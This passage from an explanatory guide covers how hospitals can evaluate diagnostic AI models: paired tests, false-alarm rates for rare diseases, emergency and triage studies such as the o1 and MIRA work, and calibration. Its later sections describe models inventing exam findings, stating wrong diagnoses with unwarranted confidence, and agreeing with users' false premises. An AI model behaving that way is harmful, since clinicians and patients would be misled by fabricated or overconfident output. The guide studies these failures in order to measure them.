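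A hospital can test whether a record-trained model is more accurate than a general one by running both on the same cases. Only the cases that exactly one model gets right help distinguish them. Suppose that in 200 cases the record-trained model alone is right in 24 and the general model alone in 16. The record-trained model leads by 4 percentage points, but two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 less than once in 300 comparisons. Zhong and colleagues used this kind of paired test, known as McNemar's test.

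Some hospitals can't send patient notes to an outside company, so their comparison should be with a general model that runs on their own computers. In Zhong and colleagues' test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters named 83.5% of the diseases from English descriptions, not reliably different from GPT-4o's 90.1%. Some models' scores depended heavily on language. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 67.8% in English and 31.4% in Chinese, so a hospital's test should use notes in the language its doctors write.

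In the same study, Zhong and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy from 47.9% to 79.3% by connecting it to a knowledge base, but they had built the knowledge base from GPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions. The result shows that a small model can find and repeat a stored answer, but not how accurate it would be on new patients.

### False alarms when the disease is rare

All the results so far concern patients who have a rare disease. A doctor who uses the software doesn't know that in advance. Take the earlier example of a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000, and raise the software's specificity from 96% to 99% while its sensitivity stays at 90%. Among 100,000 patients it still finds 45 of the 50 who have the disease, and its false alarms fall from about 4,000 to about 1,000. Its positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 1.1% to 45 / 1,045, or 4.3%. The general formula is

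PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Cutting false alarms by three-quarters is a big improvement, but more than 95% of the software's alarms are still wrong. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 99% and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
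| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.02% |

The last line is realistic. Diseases qualify for China's catalogue, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, if their prevalence is below 1 in 500,000 or they affect fewer than 1 newborn in 10,000. At a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, specificity would have to reach about 99.955% for half of the alarms to be correct.

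Software that only warned "this may be a rare disease" would be right much more often, because rare diseases together affect between 3.5% and 8% of people, by the estimate that Reese and colleagues quote. If 3,500 of 100,000 patients had one, the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give 3,150 true alarms and 965 false ones, a PPV of 77%. However, most of those 3,500 people already know their diagnosis. If one in ten did not, the software would find 315 of them and still raise 965 false alarms, for a PPV of about 25%. That may well be good enough for an inexpensive next step such as a letter to a specialist, but not for telling a family the name of a disease.

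How much false alarms matter depends on where the software is used. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call missed and delayed diagnosis a major challenge in rare-disease care, which is an argument for using the software at the first consultation, but prevalence is lowest there. False alarms are less of a problem in specialist clinics, because family doctors and local hospitals have already filtered out most children with ordinary illnesses.

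RareSeek-R1's published tests include only patients with rare diseases, so they can't be used to measure the specificity of such a warning. A model could suggest a rare disease for every child with a cough without lowering its score on these tests.

To measure specificity, a hospital also has to test the model on ordinary patients. It can use a few hundred confirmed rare-disease patients and, separately, consecutive patients from the clinic where the software will run, then calculate the positive predictive value using its own prevalence. The two groups don't need to match the real proportions, which would require 2,000 patients to include one with the disease. The hospital also has to decide what counts as an alarm. A list of ten suggestions will almost always contain a rare disease, so a stricter rule, such as counting only a rare disease ranked first, is more informative.

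The number of ordinary patients needed depends on the specificity the hospital has to show. If the software raises no false alarms in n of these patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing a specificity of at least 99% therefore requires about 300 patients with no false alarms, and showing 99.955% requires about 6,700.

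## Judging accuracy on emergency conditions

A rare-disease clinic can usually correct a wrong first diagnosis, because the child comes back and the specialists reconsider. An emergency doctor has minutes and a few lines of notes, and a patient sent home with the wrong diagnosis may not get a second chance. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the example of a fever, which could be seasonal flu or sepsis, an extreme and life-threatening response to infection that can look like flu at triage.

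Accuracy on emergencies has to be measured at a specific point in the patient's care, with missed emergencies counted separately from false alarms, because a miss usually does far more harm. The most informative test patients are those emergency doctors initially misdiagnosed, but the two best-known recent studies leave many of them out.

MetaGP's developers built it partly for emergencies, but their main emergency result concerns doctors who used the model: diagnostic accuracy rose by 53% for junior doctors and 46% for mid-level ones. MetaGP's own accuracy can't be calculated from those gains, because a doctor may ignore a bad suggestion or make good use of a partly right one. Before considering MetaGP for triage, a hospital should check the full paper for the model's unaided results on each emergency condition, including the number of patients, the number of missed cases and the information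 the model received. An average score would not be enough, because it gives a missed aortic dissection the same weight as a missed kidney stone.

The strongest published evidence on emergencies comes from general models, which did not get MetaGP's extra training on hospital records. It indicates what a language model can do with emergency notes and gives a baseline for MetaGP to beat, but it does not show how well MetaGP performs.

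### Seventy-six patients in Boston

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The preprint covers 79 patients, and the version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76. The published version also drops "superhuman" from the title.

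The researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period and took the text of each record as it stood at triage, at the emergency doctor's assessment, and at admission. At each point, o1 and two internists listed possible diagnoses from the same text, and the researchers kept the first five. Two other internists had already settled each patient's final diagnosis by reading the whole record, including later visits. They scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing its source, and a score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close. The blinding worked well, with one grader answering "can't tell" for 83.5% of the lists and the other for 84.6%.

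| Share of lists with the right or nearly right diagnosis (preprint, 79 patients) | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports published triage figures of 67.1% for o1 (51 of 76 patients), and 50.0% (38 of 76) and 55.3% (42 of 76) for the two doctors.

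Seventy-six is a small number. The usual 95% margin of error for a share s measured on n patients is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), which here gives

1.96 × √(0.671 × 0.329 / 76) ≈ 0.106,

or about 11 percentage points either way. The true figure for o1 could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 78%. The margins of the model and the better doctor overlap, but that doesn't settle whether o1 was really ahead, because all three judged the same patients. As in the earlier comparison of two models on the same cases, what counts is how often one was right and the other wrong. Suppose o1 alone was right for 11 patients and the doctor alone for 2. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If the counts were 17 and 8, the lead would still be nine patients, but chance would produce it about 11% of the time. The percentages fit both cases.

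In the preprint, the model's lead over the better doctor fell from nine patients at triage, when there was the least information to read, to three at admission. This is encouraging for a tool meant for triage, where a second opinion has the most room to help.

The study's triage text included a "presumptive diagnosis" and an urgency score alongside the nurse's note and the vital signs. Staff recorded these at the time and the two doctors saw them too, so this isn't leakage. But a hospital whose triage nurses record no such diagnosis should expect the model to score lower.

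The choice of patients matters more, because all of them were admitted to the general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The sample could not include someone whom a doctor sent home after mistaking a heart attack for indigestion, or someone who went straight to the operating theatre with a torn aorta. The study therefore measures how well o1 diagnoses patients whom the hospital had already recognised as ill enough to stay. The doctors o1 outperformed were internists, who don't normally work in triage.

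The scoring also treats all diagnoses alike. Brodeur and colleagues looked at dangerous ones separately, but only in 18 teaching cases and with an earlier release of the model, o1-preview. For each case, physicians in a previous study had listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones a doctor must consider at once because overlooking them could do serious harm. The list o1-preview gave included 92% of them in the median case, but 62% or fewer in a quarter of the cases. Although the model had a clear lead in naming the right diagnosis, its results on cannot-miss diagnoses were not reliably better than those of GPT-4, senior doctors or residents (doctors still in specialist training).

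In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said his main conclusion was that the model works with messy emergency data. The report describes a patient with a clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Rodman thought the model would be unlikely to do as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

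Outside experts mostly praised the methods but questioned how widely the result would apply. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the study tested blinded second opinions, not decisions made in real time. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge similar limits, calling the experiment a proof of concept and noting that emergency decisions often depend on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the study doesn't analyse where the model fails, so its errors might be concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms.

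Xing's objection has some support. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4o in emergency patients*, tested two general models on 328 emergency cases. The rate of accurate diagnoses was 66.5%, and the models did worse as patients got older. Accuracy could therefore be much lower for people in their eighties, who often have several illnesses and may feel little pain during a heart attack or a dissection. A hospital with many elderly patients should ask for results by age group.

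Testing on written cases can make a model look more accurate than testing on real records. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, Kilci, Okyay and colleagues (2025) used roughly 100 short cases written by three emergency specialists, each with a history and examination findings but no test results. GPT-4o named the right diagnosis in 99% of them and a human specialist in 92%, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so much of the gap of more than 30 points between the two studies comes from the cases. Written cases, like published case reports, are tidier than real records.

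### MIRA and its referees

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested a more ambitious system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, June 2026). MIRA is an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, and it runs on OpenAI's general models. It works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it questions a simulated patient by chat, asks for examination findings, orders blood tests and scans, reads the results, and then decides on a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

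The cases came from MIMIC-IV, whose records are from the same Boston hospital as the *Science* patients. MIRA gave the right diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. It did best on appendicitis (146 of 148 patients) and worst on urinary tract infections (77.6%) and pneumonia (72.4%). Two groups of doctors worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulator. On those cases, MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two specialists scored 71.1%.

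With 311 patients, the margin of error is under 4 points, and the odds that MIRA's lead over the board-certified doctors is due to chance are below 1 in 1,000 on a paired test. The doubts are about the range of cases, since all 574 patients had one of eight diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism or pancreatic cancer. MIRA did not have to diagnose aortic dissections, strokes or heart attacks, or recognise patients with nothing seriously wrong.

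A bigger limitation is that each patient needed one of the eight diseases as the main diagnosis at discharge and a matching diagnosis from the emergency department. Ferber and colleagues wanted to leave out patients whose illness nobody could have identified from the first day's data, which is reasonable if the aim is to test how well an agent uses the data it has. But the rule also excludes patients whose emergency was missed because the first diagnosis was wrong. Suppose 100 people arrive with a pulmonary embolism, and the emergency doctors recognise 85 and mistake the other 15 for something else. Only the 85 can enter the benchmark, so it can't measure how an agent would do on the other 15. If the agent gets 90% of the 85 right but would get only 50% of the 15, its benchmark score is 90% but its accuracy across all 100 is 84%.

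*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*, which uses MIRA's earlier name, AIDOC. One referee objected that every case followed a template with a single diagnosis. The researchers replied that they had used the eight labels only to select cases and score answers. The cases still included patients' other illnesses, and some patients took more than 30 drugs. In one case, the agent found and treated a dangerously high potassium level in a patient with diabetes. These details answer the criticism that the cases were simple, but the benchmark still covers only eight diseases.

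The same referee criticised the simulator for answering "N/A" whenever the agent asked for a test that the original patient never had. The researchers defended this as a safeguard against having a language model invent a plausible result, and compared it to a ward where a machine has broken down. Their choice is probably the better one, but neither side mentions in this exchange that an "N/A" can give the agent a hint. When a request for a CT scan of the lung arteries returns "N/A", the agent can infer that nobody at the time suspected a clot there. The doctors in the study had the same hint, so the comparison between them and MIRA stays fair, but the absolute scores may be too high.

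Another referee thought the simulated patient gave too clear a history, since its answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write afterwards as coherent stories. In response, Ferber and colleagues checked all 933 conversations that MIRA and the two groups of doctors had held with the patient and found none in which it gave away the diagnosis. A further 880 attempts to trick it into doing so also failed. This is good evidence that the patient didn't reveal diagnoses outright, but it doesn't rule out the subtler leakage that Zhu and colleagues found in discharge histories from the same database. The referee accepted the additional work but still held that only a trial on real patients could remove the limitation.

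Some criticisms led to changes. The first version compared the agent only with the mixed group of six doctors, four of them residents, which two referees considered too weak a standard. The researchers then recruited the board-certified group, with 7 to 11 years' experience, and MIRA still performed better. Because a model may favour text that resembles its own, they also had a physician recheck the grading done by a GPT-4o program, and found no bias in either direction. One referee asked for several thousand more cases, which the researchers declined to add. At the same referee's request, they added a warning that OpenAI may have trained its models on MIMIC-IV, which would make the reported scores an upper bound.

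Ferber and colleagues also changed details of the simulated patient to test whether accuracy would hold. Changing the patient's sex had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 17.5). They describe MIRA's performance as stable because the drop was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six changes. That seems too generous, since an experiment with 80 cases per change could easily miss a real effect. The possible 10-point drop should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone uses such a system on chest pain, where doctors already overlook heart attacks in women.

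MIRA's 88.9% and the 67% from the *Science* study are not comparable, because MIRA could order blood tests and scans from the first 24 hours, while o1 at triage had a nurse's note. The 67% is the closer guide for the triage warning described earlier, which has to appear within ten minutes of arrival, but it scores o1 on listing diagnoses, not on raising an alarm.

### Triage from a conversation

Triage nurses sort patients by urgency before anyone makes a diagnosis. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether six general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could assign the ESI level while a nurse was still talking to the patient.

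The evaluation used 425 conversations that language models had written from real emergency records with a known Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, and 50 more written by two experienced emergency clinicians. Each model assigned a level after the four opening turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again at four later points in the conversation. The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true level and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the levels, so mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

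When the models had the completed record, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and their scores did not improve as they received more of each conversation. In another test, the models and three emergency clinicians could choose when to commit to a level. The clinicians waited longer and scored at least 0.887 on 50 conversations. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, compared with 0.280 for GPT-5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3, whatever the true level was, and agreed with one another more often than with the correct level.

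Srirag and colleagues traced the problem to the opening turns. Deleting these changed the scores at every later point, while deleting turns from the middle of the conversation made almost no difference. The models could find the important details when asked, but didn't use them to revise the level. Claude and GPT together identified an average of 3.8 warning signs in the computer-written conversations of level 1 patients and 1.8 in those of level 5 patients. For the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the surprisal of the correct level (−ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that level) rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 from the first point to the last. This means that as the evidence accumulated, the probability of the right answer typically fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value.

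A patient with an aortic dissection can easily report the most telling symptoms late. A man may say at the desk that he hurt his back gardening, and only several questions later mention that the pain came on in a second, moved up between his shoulder blades, and that one arm became weak. A nurse would send him straight through at that point, but a model that gives too much weight to his first answer may leave him in the waiting room at triage level 3.

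The experiment probably exaggerates how badly such models would do in a working department. Most of the conversations were artificial, and the researchers included roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, whereas a real waiting room has few at level 1. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main tests, although switching it on did not remove the plateau. According to Srirag and colleagues, earlier studies on completed records had results ranging from models performing close to the level of physicians to models systematically overestimating urgency, as untrained doctors do. One study found that models rated marginalised patients as more urgent than others with identical symptoms.

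The triage software should run after the nurse has finished her note, when its input resembles the completed records on which models do better. Software that listens to the conversation needs its own test. A hospital can also check for anchoring by taking about 30 notes from patients who had a dissection, moving the detail that points to the diagnosis from the first line to the last, and counting how many warnings disappear.

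### How many cases it takes to rule out misses

A vendor may report that its software missed no emergencies. Whether this is impressive depends on how many emergencies there were. Suppose the true miss rate is m and the test includes n patients with the condition. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

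(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small m, ln(1 − m) ≈ −m, so m ≈ 3/n, the same bound as for false alarms on ordinary patients. Showing a miss rate under 1% takes 300 patients with the condition and no misses. If the model misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 470 patients.

The 3/n rule makes several published results look less reassuring. In a separate experiment, Ferber and colleagues gave a modified MIRA 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism and had it decide whether to admit each patient. It admitted all 38 who needed a hospital bed. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, or up to about 15% for pulmonary embolism alone, where 20 patients needed admission. MIRA achieved this partly by erring toward admission, as it also admitted 6 of the 20 embolism patients and 3 of the 22 pneumonia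 patients who could have gone home. Kilci and colleagues' set of written cases included three aortic dissections, and none of the models missed one. Three cases are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), gives an upper limit of 63%, so a model that misses more than half of all dissections could still have got those three right by chance.

The number in the rule refers to patients who have the condition, so a hospital needs many more ordinary visits than that. If 1 visitor in 200 has the condition, a hospital needs about 60,000 consecutive visits to collect 300 cases. The example department sees one dissection every ten days, so it would need more than eight years to collect 300.

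As with rare diseases, the assessor should collect the positive cases separately, here from the stored records of many hospitals. These cases are a biased sample, because hospitals can supply only the aortic dissections that somebody eventually found, and the easiest to collect are those that the first doctor recognised. The collection should therefore include patients who went home and came back within a month, as well as those diagnosed at autopsy. For these patients, the software has to read the note from the first visit, because later records describe an illness that is already obvious. Even if the software detected all of 300 textbook dissections, that would be weak evidence that it could detect those that look like a strained back.

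### Weighing misses against false alarms

Sensitivity and specificity describe the trade-off between misses and false alarms without settling it, and net benefit is a standard way to put both on one scale. It uses a threshold p, the probability of disease above which the doctors would want to act:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

Here n is the number of visits, TP (true positives) is the number of real cases flagged and FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms. The threshold p comes from the earlier comparison of harms, so p/(1 − p) equals F/M, the harm of a needless review divided by the harm of a miss. The formula converts false alarms into the same unit as cases caught, then subtracts them from the cases caught.

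In a hypothetical set of 1,000 visits, 50 patients have a serious condition. The software flags 45 of them and raises 95 false alarms. The doctors would order a test for anyone with at least a 5% chance of the condition, which means they judge a miss to be 19 times as bad as a needless test.

Software: 45/1,000 − (95/1,000) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.045 − 0.005 = 0.040

Testing everyone: 50/1,000 − (950/1,000) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.050 − 0.050 = 0

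Testing nobody also scores 0. The software is worth as much as one that caught 40 patients per 1,000 visits with no false alarms.

Measured accuracy changes with the threshold, so a vendor who quotes a single figure has chosen a threshold for the hospital. The next table shows results for the same software and the same patients at different thresholds.

| Threshold p | Needless tests that equal one miss | Net benefit of the software | Net benefit of testing everyone |
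|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.034 | −0.056 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 0.045 | 0.048 |

At the lowest threshold, testing everyone is better. The software misses five patients and spares 855 healthy people a test, so it is worth using only if doctors think a miss is less than 171 times as bad as a needless test (855/5). For a cheap blood test and a deadly disease, many would put the ratio higher. But the net benefit formula ignores capacity, and no department can give every visitor a CT scan. A hospital that cannot test everyone should look for a version of the software that raises more alarms and misses fewer patients, then compare the net benefit again.

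The comparison should also include what staff already do. Suppose the department's doctors judge a missed dissection to be 500 times as bad as a needless urgent review, as in the earlier example. Among 10,000 adults with suspicious pain, 10 have a dissection. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of them and raises 999 false warnings. If staff would have missed all 9 without it, its net benefit is (9 − 999/500)/10,000, or about 7 patients per 10,000. But if nurses already send 6 of the 10 straight to a senior doctor and the software finds 3 of the remaining 4, it adds only 3 patients. The false warnings still do as much harm as about 2 missed dissections, so the net benefit falls to about 1 patient per 10,000. The example department sees 10,000 such adults in 100 days, so the gain is equivalent to finding three or four more dissections a year, and one extra miss every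 100 days would cancel it.

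## Measuring confident wrong answers

Net benefit counts a wrong answer the same way however firmly the software states it, but doctors may treat it differently. A geneticist who reads "autoimmune hepatitis is possible, but there are no copper studies yet" will order the copper studies, but she may not if she reads "autoimmune hepatitis, 95% confident". Finding out how clinicians respond to wrong advice takes experiments with clinicians, but a hospital can first measure how often the software is confidently wrong. MetaGP's evaluation seems to offer little help here, because none of the measures Fahad and colleagues list for it compares confidence with accuracy.

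### Four failures and where they come from

If the fourteen-year-old with jaundice has Wilson disease, the software can fail this patient in four ways. An assessor should count them separately, because they have different remedies.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented finding | The output states that an eye examination showed no Kayser-Fleischer rings. Nobody examined the eyes. |
| Firm wrong diagnosis | The file contains a low ceruloplasmin result, and the output still gives autoimmune hepatitis as certain. |
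| Premature commitment | The file contains no copper studies, and the output settles on viral hepatitis instead of asking for them. |
| Accepted falsehood | The referral letter wrongly reports a normal ceruloplasmin, and the output dismisses Wilson disease although an eye doctor saw the rings. |

Models invent findings because they generate text by predicting the next token. Notes about liver patients often contain the phrase "no Kayser-Fleischer rings", so a model trained on thousands of them gives the phrase a high probability even if nobody examined the patient's eyes. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a review, sorts invented content by what it conflicts with: medical knowledge, the user's query or the model's own earlier text. The invented eye examination might conflict with none of these, because the letter didn't mention the eyes. To catch it, someone has to check the patient's file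 for the source of each finding.

Models give confident wrong diagnoses partly because their training text sounds certain. Discharge summaries and textbooks name diseases without expressing doubt, and RareSeek-R1's developers discarded the records of patients whose doctors never became sure of a diagnosis. Right-or-wrong scoring makes this worse because it rewards guessing over admitting doubt, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model that is 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, guessing would raise the average score only above 90% confidence. Developers can't simply train a model to say "I don't know", because it may then withhold answers it could have given. Hu and colleagues also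 cite evidence that models invent more about rare conditions, where training text is sparse, which is a concern for a model built for rare diseases.

Premature commitment probably comes from training on complete cases. MetaGP's fine-tuning data included two sets of exam questions in which one of the listed options is always right. RareSeek-R1's developers excluded records with missing sections or too little information, so the model had few chances to learn from sparse records. *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data* (Zhou, Zhang and Li, 2026) suggests changing pretraining so that the model represents each patient as a range of plausible conditions, which stays wide when the record contains few measurements.

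Models likely accept falsehoods from users and from documents for different reasons. People tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, so preference training can teach a model to go along with a user's mistake. Hu and colleagues describe models that agree with a wrong premise despite having the knowledge to reject it. Models likely accept errors in documents because the documents in their training examples are usually good. RareSeek-R1's training prompts, for example, paired each patient with the relevant guideline, so the model got no practice rejecting an irrelevant or mistaken one.

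### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, its answers at 95% are right 95% of the time, and so on. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The assessor sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

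ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

Out of every 100 answers the model gives, 71 are right and 15 are wrong but given with 95% confidence. Those 15 are the errors most likely to stop a doctor from looking further.

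Accuracy alone can't reveal confident wrong answers. A second model might give 60 answers at 95% confidence, with 57 right, and 40 at 35%, with 14 right. Its accuracy is also 71%, but its calibration error is zero and only 3 of its answers are confidently wrong. A third model might give 71% confidence to every answer and get 71 right. Its calibration error is also zero, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

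An assessor should therefore also report the confident error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong and given with confidence above some threshold. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 80%. At that threshold, the rate is 15% for the first model and 3% for the second.

Estimates of calibration error from small tests are unreliable. With 60 answers, chance can move an accuracy of 75% by about 11 points either way, so the first model's 20-point gap is probably real, but the 5-point gap in the other group could easily be due to chance. Some models also give nearly all their answers a confidence close to 100%, which leaves the lower-confidence groups almost empty. Assessors can avoid this by choosing the groups so that each has the same number of answers.

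### Three sources of a confidence figure

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one, but the figure can be useless for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. In *CardioLens* (2026), a benchmark of heart MRI scans, Gemma-4-31B's average confidence was 0.897 when its diagnosis was right and 0.899 when it was wrong. For InternVL3.5-38B, the averages were 0.973 and 0.975. Average confidence also rose with each round of images. Gemma started at 0.78 and finished at 0.90, while InternVL started at 0.81 and finished at 0.99. A doctor who saw this rise would reasonably think the diagnosis was becoming more certain.

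Token probabilities come from the model's own calculation, so they can't be invented as a stated confidence can. For a multiple-choice question, the assessor can read off the probability of each option's letter. Tahermazandarani and colleagues did this for questions from which they had removed the right option. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.970, but its chosen letters had an average probability of only 0.280, so the probabilities were the better warning. For GPT-4o, the probabilities were slightly higher than the stated confidence (0.883 against 0.863), although the model chose a wrong option for 62% of the questions. Token probabilities are also not always usable, because OpenAI's interface did not supply them for GPT-5 and a free-text diagnosis has no single letter to read.

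The third method is to run the model several times and measure how often the answers agree. This works with any model, but someone has to group different names for the same disease, and each extra run takes more computing. It fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports that 31 of 225 cases were misdiagnosed in all five runs. In some of those cases, the wrong answers may have differed between runs, which would have raised a flag. In a separate set of 181 liver patients, at least three of the five runs agreed for every patient, so a rule that accepted any majority diagnosis would have sent nobody for review.

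Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested whether larger models are better at judging their own answers. They gave eight open models questions about medical images, took 20 answers to each question, and used the agreement among those answers as the measure of confidence. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

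| Model family | Small (2B) | Medium (7B or 8B) | Large (32B to 38B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 29.8 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| InternVL3 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | not tested | 20.6 | 27.9 |

Every model was overconfident, and size made no consistent difference. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56% to 65% between its smallest and largest versions, but its confidence rose just as much, from 86% to 95%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help either. The largest model had 38 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the biggest commercial models, but MetaGP, at 32 billion, is within the tested range.

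Recalibration adjusts a model's stated confidence after the model has produced it. The assessor runs the model on cases with known answers, fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, and applies the curve to new cases. For the first model in the worked example, 95% would become 75% and 70% would become 65%. In Byun and colleagues' tests, a simple version of this method cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones.

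This recalibration takes little effort, and a hospital should do it using its own patients. But the curve preserves the order of the answers. The 15 confident errors in the example would drop to 75% confidence, along with the 45 right answers beside them, and would still rank above everything else. Reordering the answers requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score based on how much an answer depended on the image, which improved the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by 5.3 points on average. A rare-disease clinic could look for a similar signal in its text records, for example by checking whether deleting the findings that supposedly support a diagnosis changes the model's answer.

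### When the answer or the evidence is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 42.8% |
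| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 82.8% |

GPT-5 declined about half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because it gave its guesses lower confidence. GPT-5 looked worse on calibration error alone (0.600 against 0.486), which is a good reason to report both calibration error and confident errors. In a separate test that included the correct options, warning the models that details might be missing had little effect, and the strongest warning lowered GPT-4o's average confidence only from 0.909 to 0.895.

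The wording of the new option weakens the experiment. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so "insufficient information" was not really true, and a model that recognised that the right answer was missing had no accurate option to choose. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) avoided this problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* by telling five newer models to abstain if no option was appropriate. They mixed 250 questions without a right option among 250 ordinary ones from the US-style exam set MedQA. The models still chose an option for 55% to 81% of the unanswerable questions.

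A safety instruction to abstain unless one option was clearly correct lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Most models lost about one point of accuracy on the ordinary questions. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but lost more accuracy on those questions. Claude Opus 4.7 remained the worst at 65%.

Exam questions with a missing option poorly imitate a patient with a missing test. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) instead removes clinical information and separates the cases a doctor could still decide from those nobody could. It uses scoring systems such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts 2 points, while heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75 count 1 each, and a total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has 2 points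 and is therefore at high risk whatever the other answers are. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure but no diabetes or heart failure has 1 point without a previous stroke and 3 with one, so the risk level is unknown if the stroke history is missing.

Eight models explained the scoring systems correctly and were nearly perfect at applying them when they had every item. When a missing item meant the answer could not be determined, their accuracy with a plain prompt ranged from 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick). In 102 of the 125 errors that a physician analysed, the model filled in a plausible value for the missing item and then reasoned from it. These errors combine two of the failures in the table, because an invented finding leads to a premature commitment.

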